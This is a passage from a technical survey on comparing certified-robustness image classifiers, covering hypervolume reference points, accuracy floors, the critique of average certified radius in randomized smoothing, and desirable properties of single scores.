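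The last row sets the reference point by a common rule, which *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses. The rule takes the worst value of each measure among the undominated models and moves a tenth of the range further down. This gives SABR a lead of 50%, although the four models are the same as in the row above. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example with two invented sets, which score 44 and 40 from one reference point and 48 and 49 from another.

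*R2 v2* explains that a distant reference point favours the edges of a front, while a close one ignores every solution outside a small region. Kaulen and colleagues measure hypervolume from (0, 0), with accuracies as fractions, to track how much each search improves with more trials. At 8/255, IBP ends with the largest value, 0.213, ahead of CROWN-IBP (0.207), MTL-IBP (0.203) and SABR (0.194). Ranking the methods by these values would make the oldest one the best, partly because its front extends furthest in clean accuracy. The values probably also come from the quick verification used in the search, since three of SABR's models alone cover 0.205 after complete verification (calculated from their listed accuracies), more than the 0.194 reported for its search.

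Hypervolume also implies an exchange rate between clean and certified accuracy, and that rate depends on the reference point. For a single model and a reference point $(c_0, r_0)$, the hypervolume is $(C-c_0)(R-r_0)$ and the exchange rate is $(C-c_0)/(R-r_0)$. From (0, 0) the area is $CR$, which ranks models as the geometric mean does. For model E the rate is 1.64 from (0, 0), 1.73 from (40, 25) and 4.81 from (50, 33).

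### Choosing with an accuracy floor

Someone who wants to deploy a classifier must still pick one model. *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) treats this as a basic problem in multi-objective optimisation, since undominated solutions have no standard ordering. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) lists several ways for users to state preferences, including an exchange rate that limits how much of one objective to give up for another, and a minimum acceptable value for each objective.

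An accuracy floor is the minimum acceptable clean accuracy. The user picks the model with the highest certified accuracy among those that reach the floor. This rule gives the following choices for models A to E.

| Clean accuracy floor (%) | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| 54 | B | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| 54.5 | C | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| 55 | D | 55.29 | 34.49 |
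| 56 | E | 56.06 | 34.26 |

Every model on the front is the best choice at some floor, including D, which no weighted sum would select. The rule doesn't need weights, and an operator can apply it to measures with different units, such as clean accuracy and ACR, without normalising them. The floor can also be set on certified robustness instead of clean accuracy. An operator who must have certificates for 35% of inputs would choose B, which has the higher clean accuracy of the two models that qualify.

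Nandi and colleagues give an example of how comparing models with different clean accuracies can mislead. They compare Gaussian and uniform smoothing against $\ell_1$ perturbations, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes. Theory favours uniform noise for this norm. At noise level 0.25, however, Gaussian smoothing has the higher ACR, 0.430 against 0.331, while uniform smoothing has the higher clean accuracy, 86.4% against 76.4%. Raising the uniform noise to 1.0 lowers that model's clean accuracy to 75.2%, close to the Gaussian model's, and raises its ACR to 0.967. The same noise level affects the two classifiers very differently, so it is a poor basis for comparing them.

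They then compare three training methods at seven levels of clean accuracy, from 45% to 75%. One is consistency regularisation, which penalises a network for changing its answer under noise. Its $\ell_2$ ACR is 0.762 at 45.96% clean accuracy, 0.762 at 50.39% and 0.761 at 55.52%. A developer who maximised ACR would have no reason to prefer the third model to the first, but a floor of 55% would raise clean accuracy by almost ten points and lower ACR by only 0.001. A floor of 60% would lower ACR further, to 0.734.

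Nandi and colleagues' method has the highest ACR at all seven clean-accuracy levels when they average the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ values. In $\ell_2$ alone, it leads consistency regularisation by at most 0.011 and trails it at the 70% level. The levels are targets rather than strict floors, and all three models at the 75% level have between 74.2% and 74.6% clean accuracy. That is close enough for comparing methods, but a developer who requires at least 75% would have to reject all three.

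### Where the floor comes from

The reason for an accuracy floor has to come from the application. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. The floor is then the accuracy of an ordinary model, and no certified model in the tables above would meet it.

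An operator can also set the floor from costs. If each correct automatic answer saves one unit of money and each error costs $k$ units, the classifier breaks even on ordinary inputs at a clean accuracy of $k/(1+k)$. The floor is 53.9% when $k = 1.17$, so the rule picks B, but 55.2% when $k = 1.23$, so the rule picks D. A 5% change in the estimated cost of an error therefore changes the choice, and few operators know that cost to within 5%.

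A third option is to limit the loss of clean accuracy relative to an ordinarily trained model. Bunzel argues that businesses need this comparison because losing two points may be acceptable in exchange for protection, while losing ten may make the model unusable. Papers on robust models rarely report the ordinarily trained model's accuracy, so Bunzel collected it for the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of accuracy under AutoAttack. None of these models has certificates, but choosing a reference for certified models raises the same problem.

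The measured accuracy loss depends on which ordinary model the robust model is compared with. For the 30 ImageNet models, the mean loss is 17.88 points against the best published classifier, 9.48 against the median one and 8.52 against the same network design without adversarial training. A rule that allows a ten-point loss would reject the average robust model by the first measure and accept it by the other two. The third comparison is the natural one for someone deciding whether to add robust training to an existing system, but exact matches are hard to find, and Bunzel had them for only 90 of the 186 models.

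On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network of Mao and colleagues reaches 91.27% clean accuracy, so allowing a loss of at most ten points sets the floor at 81.27%. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the best model above that floor that Kaulen and colleagues list is a SABR network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. At 8/255 no model comes close to the floor, so the user has to accept a larger loss, a smaller guaranteed perturbation size or no certificate at all. Choosing by an exchange rate would still have produced a model at 8/255, and the user might not have noticed that it was unfit for the purpose.

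### Sensitivity to the floor

A strict floor can reject a model for a trivial shortfall. With a 55% floor, model C falls short by seven images in 10,000, so the rule selects D, which has 47 fewer certificates. The rule also gives no credit for clean accuracy above the floor. With a 50% floor, it selects A over B, as the single-size rule does. Users can reduce both problems by comparing the selected model with its neighbours on the front before accepting it, but they must then judge the exchange rate again.

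Measured accuracy also differs from accuracy on future inputs. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 54%, the standard error is about 0.5 points. To be 95% confident that a model's true accuracy is above 54%, an operator needs a measured accuracy of about 54.8%, which rules out B and makes C the choice. Testing five models gives five chances for a model below the floor to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. This raises the requirement to about 55.2% and makes D the choice.

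*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes Pareto testing, a way to reduce this penalty. It uses one set of held-out data to estimate which settings are on the front and then tests only those, so the permitted error is divided among fewer tests. This helps a lot when a search has produced hundreds of candidates, but very little for a shortlist such as A to E, whose models are all on the front already.

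The choice of floor matters as much when comparing methods. Among the four models in the hypervolume table, MTL-IBP has the higher certified accuracy at a floor of 54%, SABR at 54.5%, MTL-IBP at 55%, and SABR at 55.5%, which no MTL-IBP model reaches. The gaps at the first three floors are 0.23 to 0.47 points, below the 0.5 points that Kaulen and colleagues require to call a difference significant. A researcher who reported only one of these floors could name a winner, but reporting several, as Nandi and colleagues do, would show that the two methods are tied in this region.

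## What the average certified radius rewards

After ruling out models below a clean accuracy floor, an operator still has to rank the rest by robustness. For smoothed classifiers, the usual measure is the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it for randomized smoothing.

All 13 smoothing papers in their survey certify with the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, and seven claim the best results to date based on ACR alone. Of the three papers that improved certified accuracy at every radius, two did not report ACR.

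### A constant classifier with a high ACR

Take a classifier that gives the same answer whatever the input. Noise cannot change that answer, so all $N$ noisy copies of a picture agree. The certification procedure then uses the lowest probability consistent with $N$ identical answers, allowing a chance $\alpha$ of error. This is the $p$ for which $p^N = \alpha$, or $p = \alpha^{1/N}$. Pictures of the class that the classifier always names get the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$, and all others get zero. With $K$ equally common classes,

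$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big).$$

As $N$ grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and $\Phi^{-1}$ of it grows without limit. Sun and colleagues state this as a theorem: for any target $M$, some constant classifier has an ACR above $M$ if the certification budget is large enough. If the classes are not equally common, the most common one has a share of at least $1/K$, so the formula becomes a lower limit. The budget must exceed $\log\alpha / \log\Phi(MK/\sigma)$. (The paper's appendix prints this fraction upside down.)

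On CIFAR-10, taking more samples would not be a practical way to make a constant classifier competitive. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image and σ = 1.0, its ACR is 0.38, below the 0.534 of plain Gaussian training. It would need about $4\times10^{17}$ copies per image to match the best published model in the comparison, which has an ACR of 0.844.

Raising the noise level σ can also give a constant classifier a high ACR, without a larger budget. Its ACR grows in proportion to σ because it makes no more mistakes when the noise increases. At σ = 2.25 and the usual budget, its ACR is 0.86, higher than that of any CIFAR-10 model Sun and colleagues tested, but its clean accuracy is 10% (both figures calculated from the formula). This is a problem when ACR is used to choose σ, but not when methods are compared at one fixed σ.

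### Rankings that change with the budget

Sun and colleagues also compare two invented classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always predicts the same class. The other's base model correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every picture ($p_A = 0.9$).

| Noisy copies per picture | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, $p_A = 0.9$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|
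| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier scores higher at 50 copies, lower at 100 and higher again at 200. These gaps are small, but above 200 copies the constant classifier always scores higher. More copies can raise the other classifier's radius only to $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, while the constant classifier's radius grows without limit. At 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.91 and the other about 1.27 (calculated with the same formulas).

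Almost anyone would prefer the classifier with $p_A = 0.9$, which gets every picture right and certifies all of them up to a radius of about 1.27, while the constant one gets half of them wrong. The ACR ranking would make sense if attackers' perturbation sizes were spread evenly from 0 to 3.8, because the constant classifier would then guarantee 50% correct answers and the other one about a third. It looks absurd because few operators expect such attackers, and capping the radius anywhere below about 2.5 would reverse it.

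Budgets vary in practice, mainly because of computing time. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies per picture instead of 100,000. Standard smoothing with its large networks took 14 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, or about 39 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set. With 100,000 copies, it would take about 16 days. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that answer questions about images, and derives conditions under which budgets 100 to 1,000 times smaller make little difference. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares, so that certifying a new input no longer needs many passes through the classifier.

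Cutting the budget from 100,000 samples to 10,000 lowers the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ, so ACR values from papers with different budgets are not comparable. The toy example does not show that real models would change order, but some are close enough that they might. At σ = 1.0, MACER has an ACR of 0.760, against 0.757 for consistency regularisation. MACER certifies more images at large radii and fewer at small ones, so a smaller budget could reverse their order.

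### Why easy inputs dominate

Sun and colleagues call a picture easy if its $p_A$ is high and hard if it is below one half. The radius is $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dr}{dp_A} = \frac{\sigma}{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal curve. The density is highest in the middle of the curve and almost zero in the tails, so the same gain in $p_A$ adds far more radius when $p_A$ is close to 1. The table ignores sampling error.

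| $p_A$ | Radius, in units of σ | Slope, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.76 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 37.5 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 2,526 |

With 100,000 noisy copies, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Sun and colleagues note that raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about the same amount, extending the radius from 0 to 0.69σ. The first increase requires the base model to classify 9 more of every 1,000 noisy copies correctly, while the second requires 760 more.

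ACR is just as lopsided in how it rewards clean accuracy. If a picture's $p_A$ rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the smoothed classifier now gets it right, but this adds only 0.025σ to the total that ACR averages. Raising another picture's $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.9907 adds the same amount, even though the classifier already got that picture right.

A picture adds nothing to ACR while its $p_A$ is below one half, so slightly improving that $p_A$ doesn't help a training procedure that raises ACR in small steps. This depends partly on the formula for the radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a radius computed from the probabilities of the top two classes can be positive even when the top one is below one half. For example, if the base model gives the right class on 40% of copies and no other class on more than 20%, that formula gives a radius of about 0.29σ.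 The papers in the survey use the simpler formula, which uses only $p_A$, and the two formulas agree when there are only two classes.

The steep slope doesn't prove that training methods neglect hard pictures. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that raising $p_A$ may not be easier on easy pictures than on hard ones, so they also examined trained models.

### What training for ACR does to a model

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared the distribution of $p_A$ over the test pictures for Gaussian training and for methods designed to improve on it. The newer methods produce more pictures with $p_A$ near 1, but also more near 0. Gaussian training has the most pictures above one half, and so the highest clean accuracy. The same holds on ImageNet. They give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise certain faces.

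At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has an ACR 0.195 higher than Gaussian training. About three quarters of that lead comes from radii above 1.0, and radii below 0.5 reduce it slightly (calculated from the listed certified accuracies).

Sun and colleagues also used the average size of the training gradient to estimate how strongly easy and hard images influence the network's weights. The SmoothMix method in the table calibrates the smoothed classifier's confidence.

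| Method (σ = 0.5) | Easy / hard | Gradient, easy | Gradient, hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.45 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 0.56 |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.78 | 15.0 | 19.3 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 0.99 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 0.74 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.68 |
| CAT-RS | 4.28 | 30.5 | 7.1 | 0.76 |

Every newer method gives easy pictures more relative weight than Gaussian training does. Only CAT-RS clearly gives them more weight than hard ones, and the other three have ratios of at most 1. The ratio also doesn't follow ACR closely, since consistency regularisation has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR. The table supports a shift towards easy pictures better than the claim that all these methods prioritise them.

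### Reaching a high ACR without the hard pictures

Sun and colleagues test a training recipe that deliberately favors easy pictures. It starts as Gaussian training. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the training set, they permanently drop every picture whose $p_A$ is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This leaves 91% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0.

From then on, pictures with a larger estimated radius appear more often in training, up to about 1.6 times as often as those with a radius of zero (calculated from the sampling rule). The recipe also changes the random noise, but only when the base model classifies the noisy copy correctly. In that case, an attack looks for a noise pattern of the same length that causes an error. Because the two patterns have the same length, they are equally likely under Gaussian noise.

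The resulting CIFAR-10 models are the modified Gaussian ones from the earlier tables. They have a higher ACR than CAT-RS, the best earlier method, at every noise level, but only the lead at σ = 1.0 (0.844 against 0.815) is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. At σ = 0.5, the scores are 0.760 and 0.757. A tie would be enough to support the argument, though, and at σ = 1.0 the recipe scored higher after discarding 42% of the training images. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting step achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's ACR gain over Gaussian training.

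At σ = 0.5, the recipe's model has the lowest clean accuracy (59.3%) and the lowest certified accuracy at radius 0.25 of the seven methods tested. Tests of each step separately suggest a cause other than the missing pictures. These are the results at σ = 0.25, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training | ACR | Clean | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
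| Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 |
| Hard pictures dropped | 0.515 | 81.2 | 69.3 | 53.7 | 36.8 |
| Dropped, and easy pictures shown more often | 0.523 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 54.6 | 38.3 |
| Attacked noise only | 0.537 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 44.3 |
| All three steps | 0.564 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 |

Dropping the hard pictures and favouring the easy ones lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and raised certified accuracy at every radius above zero. The attacked noise accounts for nearly all of the drop in clean accuracy. At σ = 0.5, the first two steps also had little effect on clean accuracy, which was 68.5% against 68.7% for Gaussian training, but at σ = 1.0 dropping pictures alone lowered it by 4.7 points. At low noise, the dropped pictures may be mostly ones that the network would have got wrong anyway. The experiment shows that a model can reach a high ACR without training on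 the whole dataset, but not that ignoring hard pictures is the reason robust models are less accurate.

The certificates behind these scores are valid proofs, and the gains at large radii are substantial. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.5, Gaussian training certifies 9.4% of test images, CAT-RS 27.1%, and the recipe 29.0%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress and that other methods also improve certified accuracy at large radii, but they object to presenting this as a general improvement in robustness.

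### The distribution of $p_A$ as a replacement

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing ACR with the best certified accuracy at each radius when the certification budget is fixed. If the budget may change, they recommend publishing the distribution of $p_A$, estimated once from a large number of copies, such as 100,000. This distribution gives the share of test pictures whose $p_A$ is at least $p$, for every threshold $p$ from 0.5 to 1.

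This distribution can be converted into certified accuracy at another budget without running the network again. Suppose a device can process only 100 copies per picture, with α = 0.01, and the user needs a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0. A short search gives 0.81 as the lowest $p_A$ at which a picture can be certified. For the recipe's CIFAR-10 model, 31.6% of test pictures reach that level, and this is the expected certified accuracy, down from 36.5% at the full budget. Researchers can also recover the distribution from published certified accuracy curves.

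Under this proposal, one model is better than another if its share is higher at every threshold from 0.5 upwards. It then has higher certified accuracy at every radius and for any budget. When the two distributions cross, the rule does not rank the two models.

The certified accuracy curves of real models usually cross. Sun and colleagues tested seven methods at three noise levels, giving 63 pairs of models with the same σ. Only nine of these pairs can be ordered (counted from the certified accuracies they list): five at σ = 0.25, one at σ = 0.5 and three at σ = 1.0. No method beats Gaussian training across all thresholds at any noise level, because Gaussian training is always best at thresholds between 0.5 and about 0.65. At σ = 0.5, the recipe's model has the highest ACR but is the worst of the seven below a threshold of 0.75.

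ACR necessarily agrees with the rule on all nine pairs, because a curve that is higher everywhere has a larger area under it. On the other 54 pairs, ACR ranks one model above the other, but the distribution of $p_A$ does not. A developer who must deploy one model from one of these pairs still has to choose some other way.

The rule also works only within a single noise level. For the recipe's models, the share of pictures that reach a $p_A$ of about 0.84, which corresponds to a radius of one σ, is 69.1% at σ = 0.25, 49.6% at σ = 0.5 and 31.1% at σ = 1.0. At a radius of two σ, the shares are 59.3%, 38.9% and 20.6%. Judged by $p_A$ alone, the model with the least noise looks best, although it cannot certify anything at radius 1.0. Comparing ACR across noise levels tends to produce the opposite mistake of favoring models with more noise.

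### Deterministic certificates with a capped radius

Sun and colleagues limit their argument to randomized smoothing, and most of it does not carry over to the normalised ACR that Nurlanov and colleagues compute from interval bounds. Interval bounds certify a constant classifier at every perturbation size, so its certified radius equals the cap on every image it classifies correctly. Its normalised ACR is therefore the share of images in the class it predicts, whatever the budget or noise level. On CIFAR-10 that is 10%, while Nurlanov and colleagues' baseline, FastIBP, reached 41%. On a dataset where 95% of inputs belong to one class, a constant classifier could score 95%, but its clean accuracy would be just as misleading.

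The steep slope also disappears, because the radius comes from the bounds rather than from a probability. A picture certified at the cap cannot raise the average further. Credit is still proportional to radius, so one picture certified at the cap of 8.8/255 counts as much as eleven certified at 0.8/255.

Nurlanov and colleagues' results suggest that training for this version of ACR favours hard pictures, if anything. When their method, ACERT, can't certify a picture at any radius, it trains on the ordinary loss for that picture, so hard pictures still affect the model. In the results given earlier, ACERT with no extra weight on clean accuracy beats FastIBP by 13 points of clean accuracy and trails it by 8 points of certified accuracy at 8/255, so here it does worse at large radii, not small ones. This is a single comparison, run by ACERT's inventors with a loose verifier.

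A cap would also help with smoothing. If σ = 1.0 and the cap is 1.0, raising a picture's $p_A$ above about 0.84 adds nothing to the score, and up to that point the slope only rises from 2.5 to 4.1. The constant classifier's ACR on CIFAR-10 then could not exceed 0.1. But the same cap would not change the slope at σ = 0.25, because no radius at that noise level reaches 1.0.

### Use of ACR since the critique

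Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, and researchers still use ACR. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (September 2025) reports it next to certified accuracy at several radii and describes it as a measure of overall robustness across the test set. Sun and colleagues reject that interpretation, although readers can check it against the certified accuracies at the individual radii.

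*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies predictions of angles, which count as correct if they are within 10 degrees. For each method, it selects the noise level that maximises the area under the certified accuracy curve or the one that minimises the average error. This area is the ACR, although the paper uses "ACR" to mean certified accuracy at a single radius. Selecting by area can therefore favour high noise, as described above.

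Three of the four critics wrote *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which reports certified accuracy radius by radius. The method uses a second smoothed network to pick a noise level for each picture, and the proof holds because that network also certifies that its choice stays the same for nearby inputs. To train the second network, the researchers label each training picture with the noise level that gives the largest certified radius, and leave out pictures that no level can certify. Choosing the largest radius for every picture is the same as maximising ACR over the available noise levels, so they still use ACR to guide training after asking others to stop reporting it. They also use the CIFAR-10 model from their ACR paper as a specialist for large radii, where they describe it as the best available.

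## Which properties a single score should have

Comparing distributions of $p_A$ doesn't rank most pairs of smoothed models, and a Pareto front doesn't rank any of the models on it, so developers will keep using single scores. Six properties separate a useful score from a misleading one. None of the scores described so far has all six, partly because some of the properties conflict.

### A dominating model must score higher

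Whatever a user's preferences, a score is wrong if it puts a dominated model above the model that dominates it.

One common measure, accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy, fails this test because a model can raise it by getting more clean images wrong. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) uses this ratio to score image classifiers on 19 common corruptions, such as blur and fog, and on five attacks. Laugros and colleagues warn that an untrained network with random outputs would score 1, so they only compare models with similar clean accuracy. In one of their experiments, a standard network and an adversarially trained one both score 0.78 on brightened images. Their clean accuracies are 73.3% and 69.4%, so the standard network is about three percentage points more accurate on the brightened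 images.

The ratio of certified to clean accuracy does worse, because it can rank a model above others that dominate it. Kaulen and colleagues list a CROWN-IBP model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 49.73% clean and 34.78% certified accuracy. Models A, B and C all dominate this model, but its ratio of 0.699 is higher than theirs, which are 0.693, 0.651 and 0.636.

The adversarial hypervolume of Guo and colleagues also fails, since it was higher for the network with lower clean and attacked accuracy. Weighted sums with positive weights pass, because they rise with both measures. The geometric and harmonic means pass except when robustness is zero, where every model scores zero whatever its clean accuracy.

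Two models with different clean accuracy can tie on certified accuracy at a single perturbation size. At 2/255, an IBP model from Mao and colleagues and one from Kaulen and colleagues both have 55.99% certified accuracy, but the first has 67.49% clean accuracy and the second has 69.18%.

### Trivial models must score low

A classifier that always gives the same answer has 10% clean and 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The plain, geometric and harmonic means of these are all 10%, compared with 42% to 45% for models A to E. Plain ACR doesn't reliably give this classifier a low score, because a constant classifier's ACR grows without limit as the noise or the certification budget rises.

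Without a cap on the radius, ART has a milder form of the same weakness. At the usual budget, a constant classifier has a higher ACR than every CIFAR-10 model Sun and colleagues tested once σ is above about 2.2, but it needs a σ of about 12.4 to match the best of those models on ART. No useful network could work under that much noise, but a constant classifier is unaffected because it ignores its input. With a cap on the radius and normalisation, its ART score cannot exceed 10%.

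The ordinary network of Mao and colleagues, with 91.27% clean accuracy and no certificates, is a harder case. Its plain mean of 45.6 is higher than those of models A to E, but its geometric and harmonic means are both zero, below the constant classifier's 10. An operator who needs certificates would object to the high plain mean, and one who expects few attacks would object to the zeros. Setting minimum values for both accuracies before scoring avoids both problems.

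### The units and the cap should not change the order

Multiplying every radius by a constant leaves the ART ranking unchanged, which is the main reason Nurlanov and colleagues give for using a geometric mean. Changing the cap, however, can alter the ranking.

Sun and colleagues list clean accuracy, ACR and certified accuracy by radius for 21 CIFAR-10 models, from seven methods at three noise levels. The table gives the model with the highest ART score at each cap. The scores are calculated from Sun and colleagues' figures, using the trapezoidal rule where the cap cuts off part of the curve.

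| Cap on the $\ell_2$ radius | Model with the highest ART | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gaussian training, σ = 0.25 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Modified Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 0 |
| 2.0 | CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 |
| none | CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 |

Raising the cap from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the chosen model's clean accuracy by 19 points. At the 0.5 cap, Gaussian training is barely ahead of MACER (0.733 against 0.730), but MACER has 78.7% clean accuracy, so picking MACER instead would give a similar result.

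Dividing the ACR by the cap doesn't make scores with different caps comparable, although Nurlanov and colleagues do it for that purpose. Normalised ACR is the average height of a falling curve, so it drops as the cap rises. The CAT-RS model in the table has an ART score of 0.594 with a cap of 0.5 and 0.486 with a cap of 2.0.

The cap determines which perturbations matter, so someone who worries about larger perturbations should expect a different model to win. This dependence on the cap is a problem when nobody has a reason for the value chosen. Nurlanov and colleagues describe their cap as a perceptual limit, but its value on CIFAR-10, 8.8/255, is 10% above the conventional 8/255. A developer who has no reason to prefer a particular cap can calculate the ranking at several caps and see whether the winner changes.

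### Nothing should count twice

Normalised ACR already contains clean accuracy and can never exceed it, since it equals clean accuracy $C$ times $m$, the mean radius of the correctly classified pictures as a share of the cap. Substituting this into the ART formula gives

$$\mathrm{ART} = \sqrt{C \times C m} = C\sqrt{m}.$$

A 1% rise in clean accuracy raises ART by 1%, while a 1% rise in the average certificate raises it by only 0.5%.

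This explains much of why the tuned FastIBP model scores higher on ART. Raising κ from 0 to 0.8 increased clean accuracy by 28% and reduced $m$ by 23%, from 84% to 65%. In the ACR, the gain in clean accuracy nearly offsets the shorter certificates. ART then counts that gain again, so the score rises.

For the five-picture model, with 80% clean accuracy and an ACR of 0.38, extending the certificate of one correctly classified picture by 0.4 raises ART by 10%. Correcting the misclassified picture and giving it a certificate of 0.4 adds the same amount to the ACR but raises ART by 23%.

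Certified accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, since a picture must be classified correctly to count. This does no harm in a weighted sum, because the two terms describe different events. A picture that the model misclassifies causes an error both when it is unaltered and when an attacker has altered it, and the weights represent how often each case occurs. ART has no such interpretation, so its extra weight on clean accuracy is a by-product of the formula. Some users may want that extra weight, but they should choose its size themselves.

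### Every model on the front should be selectable

Each model on a front is the best available for some pair of requirements, so a family of scores should be able to select any of them at some setting. Weighted sums can't do this. With weight $w$ on clean accuracy and $1-w$ on certified accuracy, the choice among models A to E moves from A to B at a $w$ of about 0.02, to C at 0.29 and to E at 0.38. D is never selected, because it beats C only when $w$ is above 0.57 and beats E only when $w$ is below 0.23. On a plot of the two accuracies, D lies below the straight line from C to E. At D's clean accuracy of 55.29%, the line is at 34.74% certified accuracy, and D has 34.49%.

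This is a known limit of weighted sums. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point on a front supported if some weighted sum selects it, and unsupported otherwise. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), positive weights always lead to an undominated solution, but a convexity condition is needed to ensure that suitable weights exist for every undominated solution. If the whole front curves inward, varying the weights produces only its two ends, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates.

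Kaulen and colleagues report other cases like D. For each of eleven fronts, they list the two end models and one from the middle. In three of the eleven, the middle model is below the line between the ends, so no weighted sum would select it. The gap is 0.90 points of certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.87 for CROWN-IBP on Tiny ImageNet and 0.13 for IBP on Tiny ImageNet (calculated from the listed accuracies). In the other eight, the middle model is above the line.

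Weighted geometric and harmonic means can select points slightly below such a line, because their curves of equal score bend. D is too far below it for either. An accuracy floor does select D, and so does Chebyshev scalarisation, which *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) says can find solutions everywhere on a front. This method sets a target for each accuracy, $C^*$ and $R^*$, and selects the model with the smallest value of

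$$\max\{\,w\,(C^*-C),\ (1-w)\,(R^*-R)\,\},$$

which is its larger weighted shortfall. Suppose the targets are the best values among the five models, 56.06% and 35.35%. With equal weights, the larger shortfall is 0.86 points for D, 1.09 for E and 1.13 for C, so D wins. It wins for any $w$ between about 0.43 and 0.59.

Anyone who cares only about averages should prefer a random mixture of models C and E to model D. If an operator picks C with probability 68% and E with probability 32% for each request, the average clean accuracy is 55.29%, the same as D's. On average, at least 34.74% of the answers are correct under attack, 0.25 points more than D guarantees. Skipping D, as a weighted sum does, is therefore correct if only averages matter.

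The argument is weaker for someone who needs a guarantee on a particular input. A picture that C certifies and E does not has only a 68% chance of getting the guaranteed answer. The guarantee is certain only for pictures that both models certify. E certifies at most 34.26% of the test set, and the overlap is probably smaller because two networks rarely certify exactly the same pictures, whereas D certifies 34.49% with certainty.

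An attacker who can submit the same altered picture repeatedly also gets a new random draw of the model each time, and can keep submitting until the weaker model answers. Choosing the model based on the picture's content would stop the repeated draws but would let the attacker switch models by altering the picture. Permanently assigning one model to each device avoids both problems, but each device then has either C or E, and the average holds only across many devices.

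### The preference should be explicit and the order self-contained

The weight in a weighted sum expresses the preference between clean accuracy and certified robustness as a number that other people can question. ART and the harmonic mean imply preferences too, but readers have to derive them from the formula. The order of two models should also depend only on those two models and the stated preference. Scores that measure improvement over a baseline can break this rule.

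In *PushPull-Net*, Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024) modify the first layer of an image classifier to make it more robust to common corruptions. They score each variant by its net reduction in error compared with the unmodified network,

$$R_{\mathrm{net}} = \frac12\left(\frac{E_0-E}{E_0} + \beta\,\frac{K_0-K}{K_0}\right),$$

where $E$ is the error on clean images, $K$ is the mean error on corrupted images, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline. They consider two values of β. Setting β to 1 gives the two relative reductions equal weight. Setting it to $K_0/E_0$, which is 2.81 in their experiment, allows for the greater difficulty of reducing errors on corrupted images. Almost every variant beats the baseline with β at 2.81. For β = 1, they single out one variant that still does.

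The value of 1 makes the ranking depend on the baseline, even though it looks neutral. This happens with two of the SABR models that Kaulen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, when certified error replaces corruption error. One has 83.10% clean and 60.03% certified accuracy, and the other has 81.96% and 64.11%.

| Baseline (clean / certified accuracy, %) | Score of the 83.10 / 60.03 model | Score of the 81.96 / 64.11 model |
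|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (91.27 / 0) | −0.168 | −0.213 |
| IBP network (75.26 / 54.29) | 0.221 | 0.243 |

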